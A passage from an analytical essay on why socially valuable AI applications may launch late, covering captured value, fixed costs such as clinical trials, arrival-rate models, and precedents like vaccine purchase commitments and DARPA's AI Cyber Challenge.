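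Profit is also a weak incentive when the benefits go to someone else. A billing code for AI eye examinations helps every company that sells them, so each would prefer that a competitor obtained it. A clinic pays for the system now, while much of the financial gain from preventing blindness goes to patients and insurers years later.

If these slower steps make up most of the adoption lag, even a strong profit motive can't shorten it much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital tool needs 24 months of integration and training, followed by 36 months of trials and payment decisions. If profit doubles the speed of integration and training, the total falls from 60 months to 48. Even if integration and training took no time, the hospital would still wait 36 months, unless someone prepared the trials or the insurers before launch. For a coding tool that needs 24 months of integration and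 no trials, the same doubling would halve the adoption lag.

The track-record tool for pundits needs no clinical trial or billing code, so newspapers could adopt it quickly if they wanted to. But a newspaper doesn't lose money when its columnist makes a bad prediction, and it might lose a popular columnist by publishing their track record.

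## Applications that pay their makers too little

If newspapers printed the track-record tool's scores, much of the benefit would go to people who never paid for it. Pundits might predict more carefully if they knew they were being scored, and readers of every newspaper would benefit, but the tool's maker could charge hardly any of them. An application's *captured share* is the fraction of its value to society that its maker receives as profit. When this share is small, firms may not build an application even if its value to society far exceeds the cost of building it.

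### Why profit and social value differ

The economist Kenneth Arrow set out the general problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). An invention is information, and once it exists, another person can use it at almost no cost. Society gains most if everybody may use it for free, but then the inventor earns nothing. If the inventor charges, some people who would have benefited go without. Arrow concluded that markets will invest too little in invention, most of all in basic research.

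Even a maker with a perfect patent misses much of its product's value. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply, and the most that each customer would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. The most profitable single price is $50. At that price, the maker collects half of the product's potential value and buyers keep a quarter. The remaining quarter is lost because people who would pay less than $50 don't buy.

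Without a patent or some other protection, rivals can copy a product and push its price down towards the cost of supplying it. An AI application is easy to copy if its maker's main contribution is a clever set of instructions for a model that anyone can rent. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2004), which summarises work by the economist William Nordhaus, contrasts weather forecasting with patented drugs. Anyone can use new knowledge about forecasting, so the gains reach users through lower prices, whereas drug companies may keep a large part of the value they create. Companies still built AI weather models early, so a low captured share doesn't always prevent a launch.

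Some people can't pay for things that would save their lives. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Fist and colleagues cite a list by the grantmaker Jacob Trefethen of medical technologies that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year, including malaria vaccines and adult tuberculosis vaccines. Fist and colleagues consider all of these technologies achievable but unlikely to be available within five years. According to *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, GlaxoSmithKline shelved one candidate malaria vaccine for 15 years, and apparently began trials only when outside funders paid for them. The vaccine gave modest, short-lived protection, so its customers' poverty may not fully explain the delay.

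The same article quotes an estimate by the economist Amy Finkelstein that companies spend about 6 cents more a year on research into vaccines against a disease for each permanent $1 rise in the yearly revenue they expect from those vaccines. At first, only large firms responded, by testing vaccines they had already discovered.

Buyers may also be unable to tell a good product from a bad one. Arrow pointed out that nobody knows what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an April 2026 article on tools that help people work out what is true, describes a related difficulty. Anyone can score a forecasting tool against events, but it is hard to know whether an AI's explanation of a confusing idea clarifies it or merely satisfies the reader. A developer who spends an extra year making such explanations accurate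 may earn no more than a rival who makes them pleasant to read.

Profit can also exceed social value. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that a trader who learns something slightly before everyone else can make a fortune, although society gains little from the head start. Much of the profit comes at other traders' expense. This may be one reason hedge funds were among the first customers for AI forecasts.

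### Late payoffs and cancer trials

Firms value distant profits less than immediate ones, and patents make the difference larger. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for one when they discover a compound, so each year of testing leaves them one less year of protected sales. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) looks for the consequences in cancer research. A company normally has to show that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time when the patients were likely to live for many years anyway.

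One example is a pair of prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A biotechnology company paid for the first, which followed patients with advanced disease for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second, which was on patients whose cancer had not spread. It had a median follow-up of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

Suppose that both treatments would earn the same amount per year, that the patent term starts with the trial and that sales end with the patent. The first treatment has 17 years of protected sales and the second has two. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the first is worth about 20 times as much to an investor. American law can restore up to five years of patent life lost to trials, which would cut the ratio to about seven.

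Budish and colleagues divided patients into 201 groups by the type and stage of their cancer, then counted the clinical trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. Each ten-percentage-point increase in a group's five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials. The pattern persisted when they allowed for the number of patients or the years of life lost. Recurrent cancers, which few patients survive for long, had more than 17,000 trials, while cancer prevention had about 500.

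Budish and colleagues used blood cancers to test whether early cancers get fewer trials because scientists have fewer good ideas for treating them. For blood cancers, regulators accept blood cell counts and similar measures instead of survival, so trials don't have to last longer when patients live longer. Among these cancers, the patient groups with better survival did not have fewer trials. This is good evidence that the length of trials deters research, although blood cancers may differ from other cancers in other ways.

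A government would also prefer quick results to slow ones, so the next step was to compare public and private funders. Long trials deterred both, but private sponsors significantly more. All six cancer prevention technologies that American regulators had approved depended either on publicly funded trials or on measures used in place of survival.

In *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, Barker objects that the registry behind the study holds an unrepresentative selection of trials, all with some sponsorship from the National Cancer Institute. If he is right, this weakens the comparison of funders most, particularly as the registry didn't name the sponsor of about half of the trials. But prevention research is also scarce in Barker's own sample of industry-sponsored trials, drawn from a larger database, where only 2.3 per cent listed prevention as their main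 purpose.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* presents its results as contradicting the study, because drug companies mostly sponsor trials on breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and survival is high for three of the four. But these cancers are also very common, so the size of the market could explain the companies' interest. That explanation also fits well with the paper's other finding, that trial funders showed little interest in treating cancer in African countries.

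Drug companies don't neglect cancer as a whole. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* cites 4,006 randomised trials of cancer drugs in 2017, about half of all drug trials, and suggests that high returns may have drawn in too much money. So the problem is mainly which patients cancer research is for.

Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits for trial results. Only part of that loss comes from private firms' reluctance to run long trials, since slow trials would hold back even a government that cared only about patients. The researchers could not tell how much of the reluctance comes from patents and how much from impatient managers. The distinction matters for AI because software companies depend less on patents than drug companies do. An AI-designed drug faces both problems,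 while an AI tutor whose benefits appear ten years later faces mainly managers' impatience.

### How much innovators keep

Nordhaus estimated the share of the value of new technology that innovators kept in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He worked out how far advances in technology had raised producers' profits and how far they had lowered prices for consumers. He put the innovators' share at about 2.2 per cent.

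According to NBER, this figure combines an initial share of 7 per cent with a 20 per cent yearly decline in the innovator's profits, as patents expire and competitors imitate or improve on the product. If society's benefit continues unchanged, and r is the rate at which we discount the future, the innovator's share of the whole is

0.07 × r / (r + 0.20).

This gives 2.2 per cent when r is about 9 per cent. It gives 0.9 per cent when r is 3 per cent, because a lower r puts more weight on the distant years when only society still benefits.

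In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create. Some evidence suggests they keep even less in computing and telecommunications, where imitators follow quickly and copying information costs little.

But Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 per cent is probably too low to use in judging when a typical application breaks even. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment, while a firm deciding whether to build something also counts the revenue that covers its costs and a normal return. On the other hand, his data include only innovations that somebody made, and applications that firms have passed over may offer their makers even less.

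### From a low share to a delay

A low captured share postpones the break-even date just as imitators do when they take part of a firm's revenue. Let B be an application's value to society and s the captured share. The cost of building the application has to fall to sB, its value to its maker, instead of only to B. When costs fall at rate d, this takes a further

ln(1/s) / d years.

The table shows the extra delay for several captured shares.

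| Captured share | Costs fall tenfold a year | Costs halve each year | Costs fall 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 years | 1.0 years | 14 years |
| 10% | 1.0 years | 3.3 years | 46 years |
| 2.2% | 1.7 years | 5.5 years | 76 years |
| 0.1% | 3.0 years | 10 years | 138 years |

The delay depends much more on how fast costs fall than on the exact share of the value that the maker captures, so the doubts about Nordhaus's figure matter less than they might seem. If costs halve every year, a maker who captures a thousandth of the value enters the market only ten years later than one who captures all of it. The last column is closer to ordinary industries, where costs fall slowly and capturing a small share can delay a product by a lifetime.

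Some or all of this delay may also pass before the application is viable. For example, an application might be worth $1 billion to society, with its maker capturing $22 million. If it costs $10 million to build on the viability date, a firm can profit at once, and the low captured share doesn't lengthen the launch lag. Low capture holds back applications whose total value is modest or whose costs are high.

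### Costs that AI does not reduce

The formula assumes that the whole cost keeps falling, but clinical trials, regulatory approval and sales visits may get no cheaper. Let F be this fixed part of the cost and A the part that AI makes cheaper, so that the total after t years is F + Ae^(−dt). An application that isn't yet profitable on its viability date then breaks even after

(1/d) × ln(A / (sB − F)) years,

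provided that sB is greater than F. If it isn't, the application never arrives commercially.

For example, suppose an application is worth $500 million to society and $11 million to its maker, and has $20 million of costs that halve every year. If there are no other costs, it breaks even after about 10 months. Adding fixed costs of $5 million extends the wait to 1.7 years, and adding $10 million extends it to 4.3 years. If fixed costs are $11 million or more, no firm will ever build it, although society would gain many times what it costs.

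A wait of several decades is very unlikely in this example. Break-even would take 20 years only if the captured value exceeded the fixed costs by just about $19. When costs fall quickly, an application either becomes profitable within several years or never does.

The wait for an application can be long but finite if its fixed costs exceed the value its maker captures and that value grows slowly. If the fixed costs are twice the captured value, and that value grows by 3 per cent a year, it takes about 23 years to catch up. The wait could end sooner if regulators accepted a quicker measure of success, as they did for blood cancers, or if a government, charity or group of volunteers built the application without expecting a profit.

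This partly settles a disagreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt found it hard to imagine bringing a key application forward by decades, while Fist and colleagues warn that some benefits may never arrive. If an application only needs computing and programming to become cheaper, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are almost certainly right. If its fixed costs exceed what its maker could earn, commercial incentives give us no reason to expect it within decades. Whether Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are right then depends on how soon somebody would build it for other reasons.

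### Replication and unpatentable treatments

Automated replication of studies, one of IFP's examples, has a low captured share because a failed replication is most valuable to the many scientists who would otherwise build on a false result, and it is hard to charge them for it. Companies pay for replication when their own money is at risk. In 2012, Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with six. They did not publish a list of the failures, so other laboratories could keep relying on those studies.

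Replication includes two kinds of work with very different costs. An AI agent can check whether a paper's data and code produce its published results, mostly for the cost of computing. Journals and research funders have some reason to pay for this, so the model predicts a launch within a few years of viability. Repeating a laboratory experiment also requires cells, chemicals, equipment and staff. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which relied on charitable funding, planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50 of them in eight years. The original papers often lacked essential details, and AI might fill in some of them, but someone still has to do the experiments.

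New uses for old drugs are an even harder case. A company can sometimes patent a new use, but it can't easily stop doctors from prescribing a cheap generic version. It therefore captures close to none of the value, while the trial that proves the new use may cost tens of millions of dollars. AI can make it much cheaper to find promising candidates, but each one still needs a trial. Every Cure, a charity, uses AI to score approved drugs against known diseases, and an American government agency awarded it more than $48 million in 2024. The search tool exists because someone other than a profit-seeking firm paid for it.

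Public funders can act quickly when they see an emergency, but most diseases never receive that kind of attention. In March 2020, the publicly funded RECOVERY trial began testing existing drugs on British hospital patients with COVID-19, which no company had a strong reason to do. By June it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap, decades-old steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

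### Tools for reasoning and negotiation

Forethought's design sketches from February 2026 describe tools for reasoning and coordination, and the share of their value that makers can capture probably varies widely. A company would pay for automated briefings that prepare its managers for a decision, because it benefits from the better decision. It has less reason to pay for *provenance tracing*, which would show readers where a claim came from and how robust it is, or for *rhetoric highlighting*, which would flag persuasive but misleading sentences. Many of the people who would benefit from these two tools are outside the company, and some potential buyers would not want their own sentences flagged.

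The same technique can be profitable in one use and unprofitable in another. Automated negotiation already has commercial customers. In 2021 Walmart began a trial of a chatbot from the startup Pactum that negotiated terms with smaller suppliers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers in the trial, and Walmart kept the savings. If a similar tool helped two governments avoid a war, the benefit would be vastly greater, but its maker could collect only a fee from a few foreign ministries. Each ministry would want years of proof that the tool was secure and impartial, and providing that proof is part of the maker's fixed cost.

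The best experimental evidence that such a tool can work comes from a study of group discussion by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in *Science* in 2024. They tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the winning statement. Members then criticised it, and the AI revised it in response.

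More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to write well, so the result doesn't show that the AI could beat a professional. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the AI's mediation, and the team found similar effects in an online citizens' assembly that represented the British population.

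This is strong evidence that a useful version was viable by 2024, at least for short written discussions. It doesn't show that anyone would buy one, since the researchers paid their participants. Citizens in general gain most from a calmer political debate, but the likely customers are local councils and ministries, which may not want the public to agree on something they oppose.

### Unbuilt or unwanted

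In its April 2026 article, Forethought claims that several tools for reasoning could be highly useful if someone built them today, and that nobody has. It argues that the main obstacle two years earlier was the quality of AI models, but that the lack of serious development work now matters more. The article doesn't specify which tools it means or describe an attempt to build one, so the claim is an informed judgement by people who want more such tools.

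A tool may be missing for at least three other reasons. The models may still make too many errors. Many people might use the tool but too few would pay for it (a low captured share). Or people might not want it even for free. A good free version would help distinguish these cases. If it quickly attracted both users and paying customers, the tool had only lacked a developer. Heavy use with little revenue would point to a low captured share. If the version worked well but hardly anyone used it, demand was weak.

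The absence of a product does not prove that demand is weak. Even ChatGPT's developers underestimated how many people would want it. But ChatGPT helped users with their own tasks, and the closest precedents for tools that improve public debate are less encouraging. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has rated politicians' statements since 2007 and publishes a scorecard for each politician. It has many readers, but it belongs to a non-profit institute and has relied on donations, grants and payments from social media companies. This seems to be more because it captures little of the value it creates than because people lack interest.

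The problem for forecasting looks more like weak demand. People have known for years how to produce well-calibrated forecasts, yet few governments or companies use them regularly, and the British prime minister's office set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it. Even a cheaper or more accurate forecast may be of little use to an official choosing a policy if it predicts an event that someone else chose, and a public track record can still embarrass powerful people.

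Forethought acknowledges part of this, listing adoption and trust among the obstacles that will matter more as AI makes development cheaper. It also thinks investors are probably already willing to fund forecasting tools. They would have good reason to, since a forecasting tool's skill can be proven and traders will pay for it. The unbuilt tools in Forethought's sketches are mostly ones whose benefits spread across the public. If a shortage of developers were the main problem everywhere, we would also expect many unbuilt tools that businesses are eager to buy.

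The claim is therefore plausible about what developers could build, but a shortage of developers probably explains only some of the gaps. A charity could test this fairly cheaply for the track-record tool by grading a hundred well-known pundits, putting the scores on a free website and offering them to newspapers. If readers came back every week but wouldn't subscribe, the tool would be useful but the market would be unlikely to support it. If almost nobody came back, launching a better version two years sooner would achieve very little.

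## How far one actor can bring an application forward

Suppose a charity finds an application that people want but nobody has launched. If the charity funds it, how much sooner it arrives depends mainly on when somebody else would have launched it. The charity can't know that date in advance, but a simple model shows how much it matters.

### The gain from one more project

Let a be the arrival rate from everyone else's efforts and b the rate that a new project adds. When rates are small, they are almost the same as the chance of a launch in a given year, but they can exceed 1. At a rate of 2, the average wait is half a year. If both rates stay constant and the project doesn't affect anyone else's work, the expected wait falls from 1/a to 1/(a + b). The gain is

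1/a − 1/(a + b) = b / (a(a + b)).

Suppose first that the field is crowded, with four startups that would each take two years on average (a = 2). If the charity funds a project as strong as all four together (b = 2), it doubles the total effort and cuts the expected wait from six months to three.

In a neglected field, a might be 0.1, so the average wait is ten years. A project half as strong as the previous one (b = 1) cuts that wait to 11 months, a gain of about nine years. However much the charity spends, its average gain can't exceed 1/a, because it can't launch before the viability date.

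A funder who doesn't know whether a field is crowded or neglected should average the gains for the two cases, not the rates. A project with b = 1 gains two months if the field is crowded and nine years if it is neglected. At even odds, the expected gain is 4.6 years, most of it from the chance that the field is neglected. Putting the average rate of 1.05 into the formula instead gives less than six months.

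Waiting makes it clearer whether a field is neglected. If no one launches the application within two years of its becoming viable, the odds that the field is neglected rise from even to about 45 to 1, although the funder has lost those two years. This assumes the funder dated viability correctly. If models could not support the application during those two years, the lack of a launch is not evidence about the competition.

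### When building gets cheaper every year

The gain of nine years assumes that other people's arrival rate stays at 0.1 for a long time. But as building gets cheaper, more people can afford to try. Suppose the rate starts at a and grows continuously at rate g. The median wait is then

ln(1 + g ln 2 / a) / g years.

The table applies this to an arrival rate that starts at 0.1, with and without a project that adds a constant rate of 1. (The median wait at a constant rate of 0.1 is 6.9 years, less than the average of ten, because a few very long waits raise the average.)

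| Other people's arrival rate | Median wait without the project | Median wait with the project | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1 | 6.9 years | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| Doubles every year | 2.5 years | 7.4 months | 1.9 years |
| Rises tenfold every year | 1.2 years | 6.9 months | 8 months |

If the rate rises tenfold every year, one actor could bring an application forward by only months, even if almost nobody is working on it today. This is probably the best argument for Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's view that nobody could move a key application by decades, because it holds even if firms aren't interested in the application now.

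The arrival rate won't always keep pace with falling costs, because someone also has to notice the opportunity and have a reason to pursue it. For the track-record tool for pundits, cheap programming could be enough, because a hobbyist might build one over a weekend without hoping to earn anything. Where a large part of the cost doesn't fall, as with an application that needs a clinical trial, the first row of the table may be more accurate than the last.

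### What shrinks the gain

The model also assumes that nobody reacts to the new project. In its appendices on AI tools, Forethought warns that a funder may only displace work the market would have paid for, and that progress may then return to its old path once the funding ends.

If half the other developers in the crowded field give up when they hear about the charity's project, the combined rate is 3 instead of 4, and the charity brings the application forward by two months instead of three. A weak project can cause a delay. If it adds 0.5 to the rate but scares off developers who would have contributed 1, the expected wait rises from six months to eight. Developers might give up because investors don't want to compete with a free product, or because the charity has hired engineers who would otherwise have built a commercial one.

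Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to react, and that funders can choose applications that it rewards little. In a neglected field there is hardly anyone to displace. A successful demonstration can also attract other developers, which makes the gain larger than the formula implies.

The gain also shrinks if others can soon copy the work cheaply. If a charity spends $1 million on a tool that anyone could build a year later for $100,000, it has paid ten times as much to get the tool at most a year sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that it is sometimes better to wait and have the work done cheaply. Forethought's appendices suggest looking for work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments that must wait for living things to grow or fall ill.

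Better models can also make a method obsolete. Forethought's example is automated translation, where deep learning replaced earlier tools. A tool that has already launched will still have benefited its early users, so the loss is greater when better models arrive before launch. Suppose a team needs 18 months to build an application around today's models, but a model released in month 12 reduces the job to two months. A rival that waited could launch in month 14, while the team is still working. Forethought therefore favours projects that bring benefits quickly, and general resources such as good datasets, over software written for one model.

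### Finnveden's tests for durable work

In an August 2024 article for Forethought on AI tools that help people find out what is true, Lukas Finnveden proposed two tests for avoiding these problems. He expected much of the work that improved such tools in the short run not to matter after a couple of years.

His first test is whether more computing power would solve the problem anyway. It draws on computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods with researchers' own knowledge built in. The second test is whether companies already have strong reasons to solve the problem, because they will probably do it better and with more money.

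A forecasting program that takes a model through a fixed series of steps does badly on the first test. Finnveden expected future systems to move flexibly between different kinds of reasoning. Improving general AI agents fails the second test because every large AI company wants better agents.

One project he thought would pass both tests is automatic question writing. One AI writes a question about tomorrow's news, another forecasts the answer, and a third reads the next day's newspaper and records what happened. More computing power lets people generate more questions for testing and training forecasters, so the method benefits from the same trend that makes other methods obsolete.

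He also wanted developers to try training models on documents in chronological order. A model that had read nothing written after 2015 could make forecasts about 2020 that researchers could score immediately. Developers would have to choose this order before an expensive training run began, and few would risk it unless small trials had shown that it didn't damage the model. A company with more money later could run those trials faster, but it couldn't skip them.

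There are several replies to the tests. In *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting*, which Finnveden lists among earlier work, Ozzie Gooen expects tools of this kind to need a lot of software around the model, but he leaves open how much that software will matter compared with better models. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that a temporary improvement can be worthwhile if it comes at a critical time or helps produce useful data faster.

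Finnveden saw some value even in work that doesn't last. The people who do it learn skills they can apply to the next model, and a demonstration may persuade a government or an AI company to invest. He was unsure how often this would happen, since people may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is and pay little attention to a demonstration in one field.

Later developments in forecasting mostly support his caution. Astral Codex Ten estimates that specialised systems lead general models by only about six months, and their developers keep that lead only by continuing to rebuild them. Within two years of his article, forecasting had also attracted startups that sell to hedge funds, so a funder can't assume that a field will stay neglected.

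The tests favour datasets and research methods over finished products, so a charity could pass both with an excellent dataset and still help nobody if no one builds the application that needs it.

### Choosing what to speed up

The best way to speed up an application depends on what is holding it back. The table sets out the main options.

| Method | Obstacle it removes | Date it mainly moves | When it achieves little |
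|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Models have too few examples of the task | Viability | Models learn the task without them |
| Evaluation methods | Developers can't tell whether a change helped | Viability | The score rewards the wrong thing |
| Software around models | A capable model lacks tools or instructions | Launch | The next model doesn't need them |
| Allocation of computing power | Its owners are spending it on other things | Viability or launch | Something else is holding the work back |
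| Preparation of users | Institutions aren't ready to use the product | Widespread use | The product never arrives |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Makers expect too little revenue | Break-even, and so launch | Firms would have built it anyway |

Data collection is attractive partly because some data can't be recovered later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest saving the working notes and conversations behind finished research, so that developers can later train AI to do similar work. If nobody records a research group's meetings in 2026, developers can't train a better model on them in 2030. In its April 2026 article, Forethought points out that such collection happens at human speed, so abundant AI labour may not make it much faster. It also recommends designing ways for AI systems to generate their own training data, because models may be able to learn from a good process of this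 kind before they can invent one.

A good evaluation method lets developers improve a system automatically. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, could learn by playing against itself because the winner of each game was always clear. A good method also gives competing developers a target. A charity that publishes a test for negotiation tools doesn't compete with their makers, so it can help all of them deliver sooner with little risk of displacing them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that offering a prize for better tests might do more than collecting data directly.

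Computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research. According to Forethought, anyone willing to use enough of it will be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly. One decision by an AI company's leaders could then achieve more than years of work by a small team. But if a company can build the tool in weeks by using a lot of computing power, a second company can catch up in weeks too. Deciding early therefore brings the tool forward only by the time it would have taken somebody else with enough computing power to make the same choice.

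Work with users may have more lasting effects. People tend to trust tools that others already use, so an early tool can keep its position after better ones arrive. Forethought sees this as both a danger and an opportunity, since the tool that wins people's trust may not deserve it. For the track-record tool, a charity could start by agreeing with a few newspapers on how to display the scores and how a pundit could challenge one. If the newspapers kept to the agreement, this would save time after launch, whoever built the tool.

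Prizes and purchase commitments raise what the maker expects to earn, so they can undo the delay caused by makers capturing only a small share of an application's value. They bring the application forward by a few years at most if the whole cost of building it is falling quickly, but by far more if fixed costs would otherwise keep every firm out. Suppose an application has $10 million of fixed costs and would earn its maker only $5 million. A credible promise to buy $15 million worth could make it profitable immediately.

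### What the pneumococcal vaccine commitment moved

The best-studied purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help poor countries buy them. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* that companies hesitate to invest in such vaccines partly because buyers can demand a low price once a factory is built. A promise made in advance reduces that risk.

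The donors tied the money to capacity because, with only a subsidy on each dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, just more slowly. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, out of a projected need of 200 million, secured 15 per cent of the fund. In return it accepted a maximum price of $3.50 a dose for ten years. GSK and Pfizer both made that promise in 2010.

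By 2018, nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries were receiving the pneumococcal vaccine. To estimate how much the advance commitment had helped, Kremer and colleagues compared this vaccine with the one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi, the organisation that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, supported both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance commitment. Its coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than the rotavirus vaccine's did.

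In an online appendix, Kremer and colleagues calculate that 67 million children would have gone unvaccinated if the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus one. For each year, they multiply the gap between the two vaccines' relative coverage by worldwide pneumococcal coverage and by the number of infants in the eligible countries, then add up the results.

Rotavirus is a weak comparison, however. According to Rethink Priorities' *Vaccine delivery*, its delay was mainly due to the recall of an early vaccine and to companies first testing the later ones only in Europe and the Americas. A global recommendation had to wait for studies elsewhere. The World Health Organization recommended rotavirus vaccination worldwide in 2009, three years after the starting point Kremer and colleagues used, but it recommended the pneumococcal vaccine before their starting point for that vaccine.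 Counting rotavirus from 2009 is a crude correction, but it would reduce the advantage from almost five years to about two, so the result depends heavily on the comparison.

Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the commitment, acknowledge that they lack a valid counterfactual for the programme as a whole. They don't know when companies would have developed the vaccines without it, or what those companies would have charged. They argue that the vaccine saves lives so cheaply that even a small chance of having sped up its use would justify the commitment.

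The commitment almost certainly did not make the first suitable vaccines appear sooner. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation for Gavi, found that two vaccines were already in late development when donors chose pneumococcal disease, and that both became available when their makers had expected. MSF Access Campaign (2020) makes the same criticism more sharply, noting that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and arguing that price was the obstacle for poor countries.

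The commitment probably did increase the supply and use of the new vaccines. They reached Gavi countries one year after rich countries, compared with nine years for the earlier pneumococcal vaccine. Within six years, 53 Gavi countries had introduced them, while 19 had introduced the rotavirus vaccine at the same stage. But Boston Consulting Group couldn't attribute these results to the commitment alone, because Gavi also paid more than $1.1 billion towards the vaccines from other funds, and earlier campaigns had already convinced many governments that their countries needed the vaccines. A second evaluation for Gavi concluded that the commitment did accelerate uptake, but that demand might have been high without it.

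One attempt to help future buyers also slowed the vaccine's spread. UNICEF, which ran the purchasing, held back part of the expected orders to attract a third manufacturer. GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they might have, and shortages delayed some countries' programmes. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, didn't qualify until 2019.

Software would need a different design, because copying a program requires no factory. A commitment for an outbreak-monitoring tool might pay its maker for each hospital that uses it. Kremer and colleagues recommend asking recipients to pay a small share, especially for products still far off, so that donors don't pay for something that meets its specification but nobody wants. That safeguard would suit many AI tools with uncertain demand.

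### Covid-19 vaccines

Governments spent far more to speed up vaccines against Covid-19. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain and the United States authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. By that comparison the world gained about three years, but much else had changed since the 1960s, so it doesn't show how much any one government or company contributed.

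If the United States had not supported Moderna's development, the first American authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine would probably have come on the same date. Pfizer and Moderna both began their large American trials on 27 July 2020, and Pfizer received authorisation a week before Moderna. The American government had contributed nearly $1 billion to Moderna's development. Pfizer took no American development money, although it had an advance order worth $1.95 billion, and its partner BioNTech received German public funds.

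The support did more to increase the number of doses and protect against failure. In early 2020 nobody knew which vaccine would work, so a second strong project greatly reduced the risk of a long wait. Governments also paid companies to build manufacturing capacity before the trials had finished. Amrita Ahuja and colleagues concluded in *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that buyers who want vaccines quickly should fund this capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure.

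Money can't recreate some of the other conditions. Scientists had already learned from work on a related coronavirus how to stabilise the protein the vaccines use. The virus was also spreading so widely that Pfizer's trial of more than 43,000 people needed only a few months to reach 170 cases, enough for a clear result. A trial of the same size could have taken years if the disease had been rare.

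### The AI Cyber Challenge

The closest precedent among AI applications is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition announced in August 2023. It offered nearly $30 million in prizes for systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. At the semifinal in August 2024, the teams' systems found 37 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 25 per cent. At the final a year later, they found 77 per cent and repaired 61 per cent. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

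These gains don't measure how much the prize helped, because general AI models improved greatly between the two rounds and the tests also changed. A fair comparison would need similar teams working over the same year with the same models but no prize.

Other developers were also ahead or close behind. Google announced in November 2024 that its Big Sleep AI had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In October 2025, two months after the final, Google DeepMind presented CodeMender, which repairs flaws automatically, and OpenAI began testing a similar agent, Aardvark, with selected users. The prize therefore probably brought the first useful systems forward by months at most.

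But the prize may have caused some of that competition. Google's researchers said they chose SQLite because a team in the DARPA semifinal had found a less serious flaw in it. The prize also changed who could use the results, since DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software. The prize may have brought the application forward by more time for volunteers who maintain free software and can't afford a commercial service than for a large company.

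### When a shift of decades could happen

These cases support a shift of months to a few years, not decades. The pneumococcal commitment may have brought widespread use forward by two to five years, the whole world's response to Covid-19 was perhaps three years faster than the previous record for vaccine development, and the cyber prize probably saved months.

In the arrival-rate model, an average gain of 20 years requires an arrival rate that starts below 0.05 and stays low. At a constant rate of 0.02, the median wait is 35 years, but if the rate grows by 10 per cent a year, the median falls to 15. A 20-year gain would therefore require building to stay expensive, or potential builders to stay uninterested, for a very long time.

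In 2005, scientists reported that an Ebola vaccine developed in a Canadian government laboratory protected monkeys. Large trials in people did not start until the West African epidemic that began in 2013, because no company expected to earn much from a vaccine for a rare disease of poor countries. A funder could have paid for the early human safety trials years sooner. But it would still have needed an outbreak to prove that the vaccine worked, which limits how much of the roughly decade-long delay it could have removed.

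An AI application could wait as long if it needed a costly trial, earned its maker almost nothing and interested no government or charity. Another application might depend on data that take decades to collect. Suppose a tool for preventing dementia needs health records that follow the same people for 20 years. If a charity starts collecting them now, the tool could become viable in 2046. If nobody else would have started until 2046, the charity has brought the tool's viability date forward by 20 years.

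Both possibilities require everyone else to ignore the opportunity for decades, and the tool to have no adequate substitute. That is least plausible for an application whose importance is widely recognised, and more plausible for one that would mainly help people with little money or political influence, since others may know that it matters and still not pay for it.

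## How far an application can be held back

An application arrives when the first unrestrained supplier offers it, so anyone who wants to delay it has to stop every team that could launch it, whereas a charity that wants it sooner needs only one team to succeed.

### The next supplier

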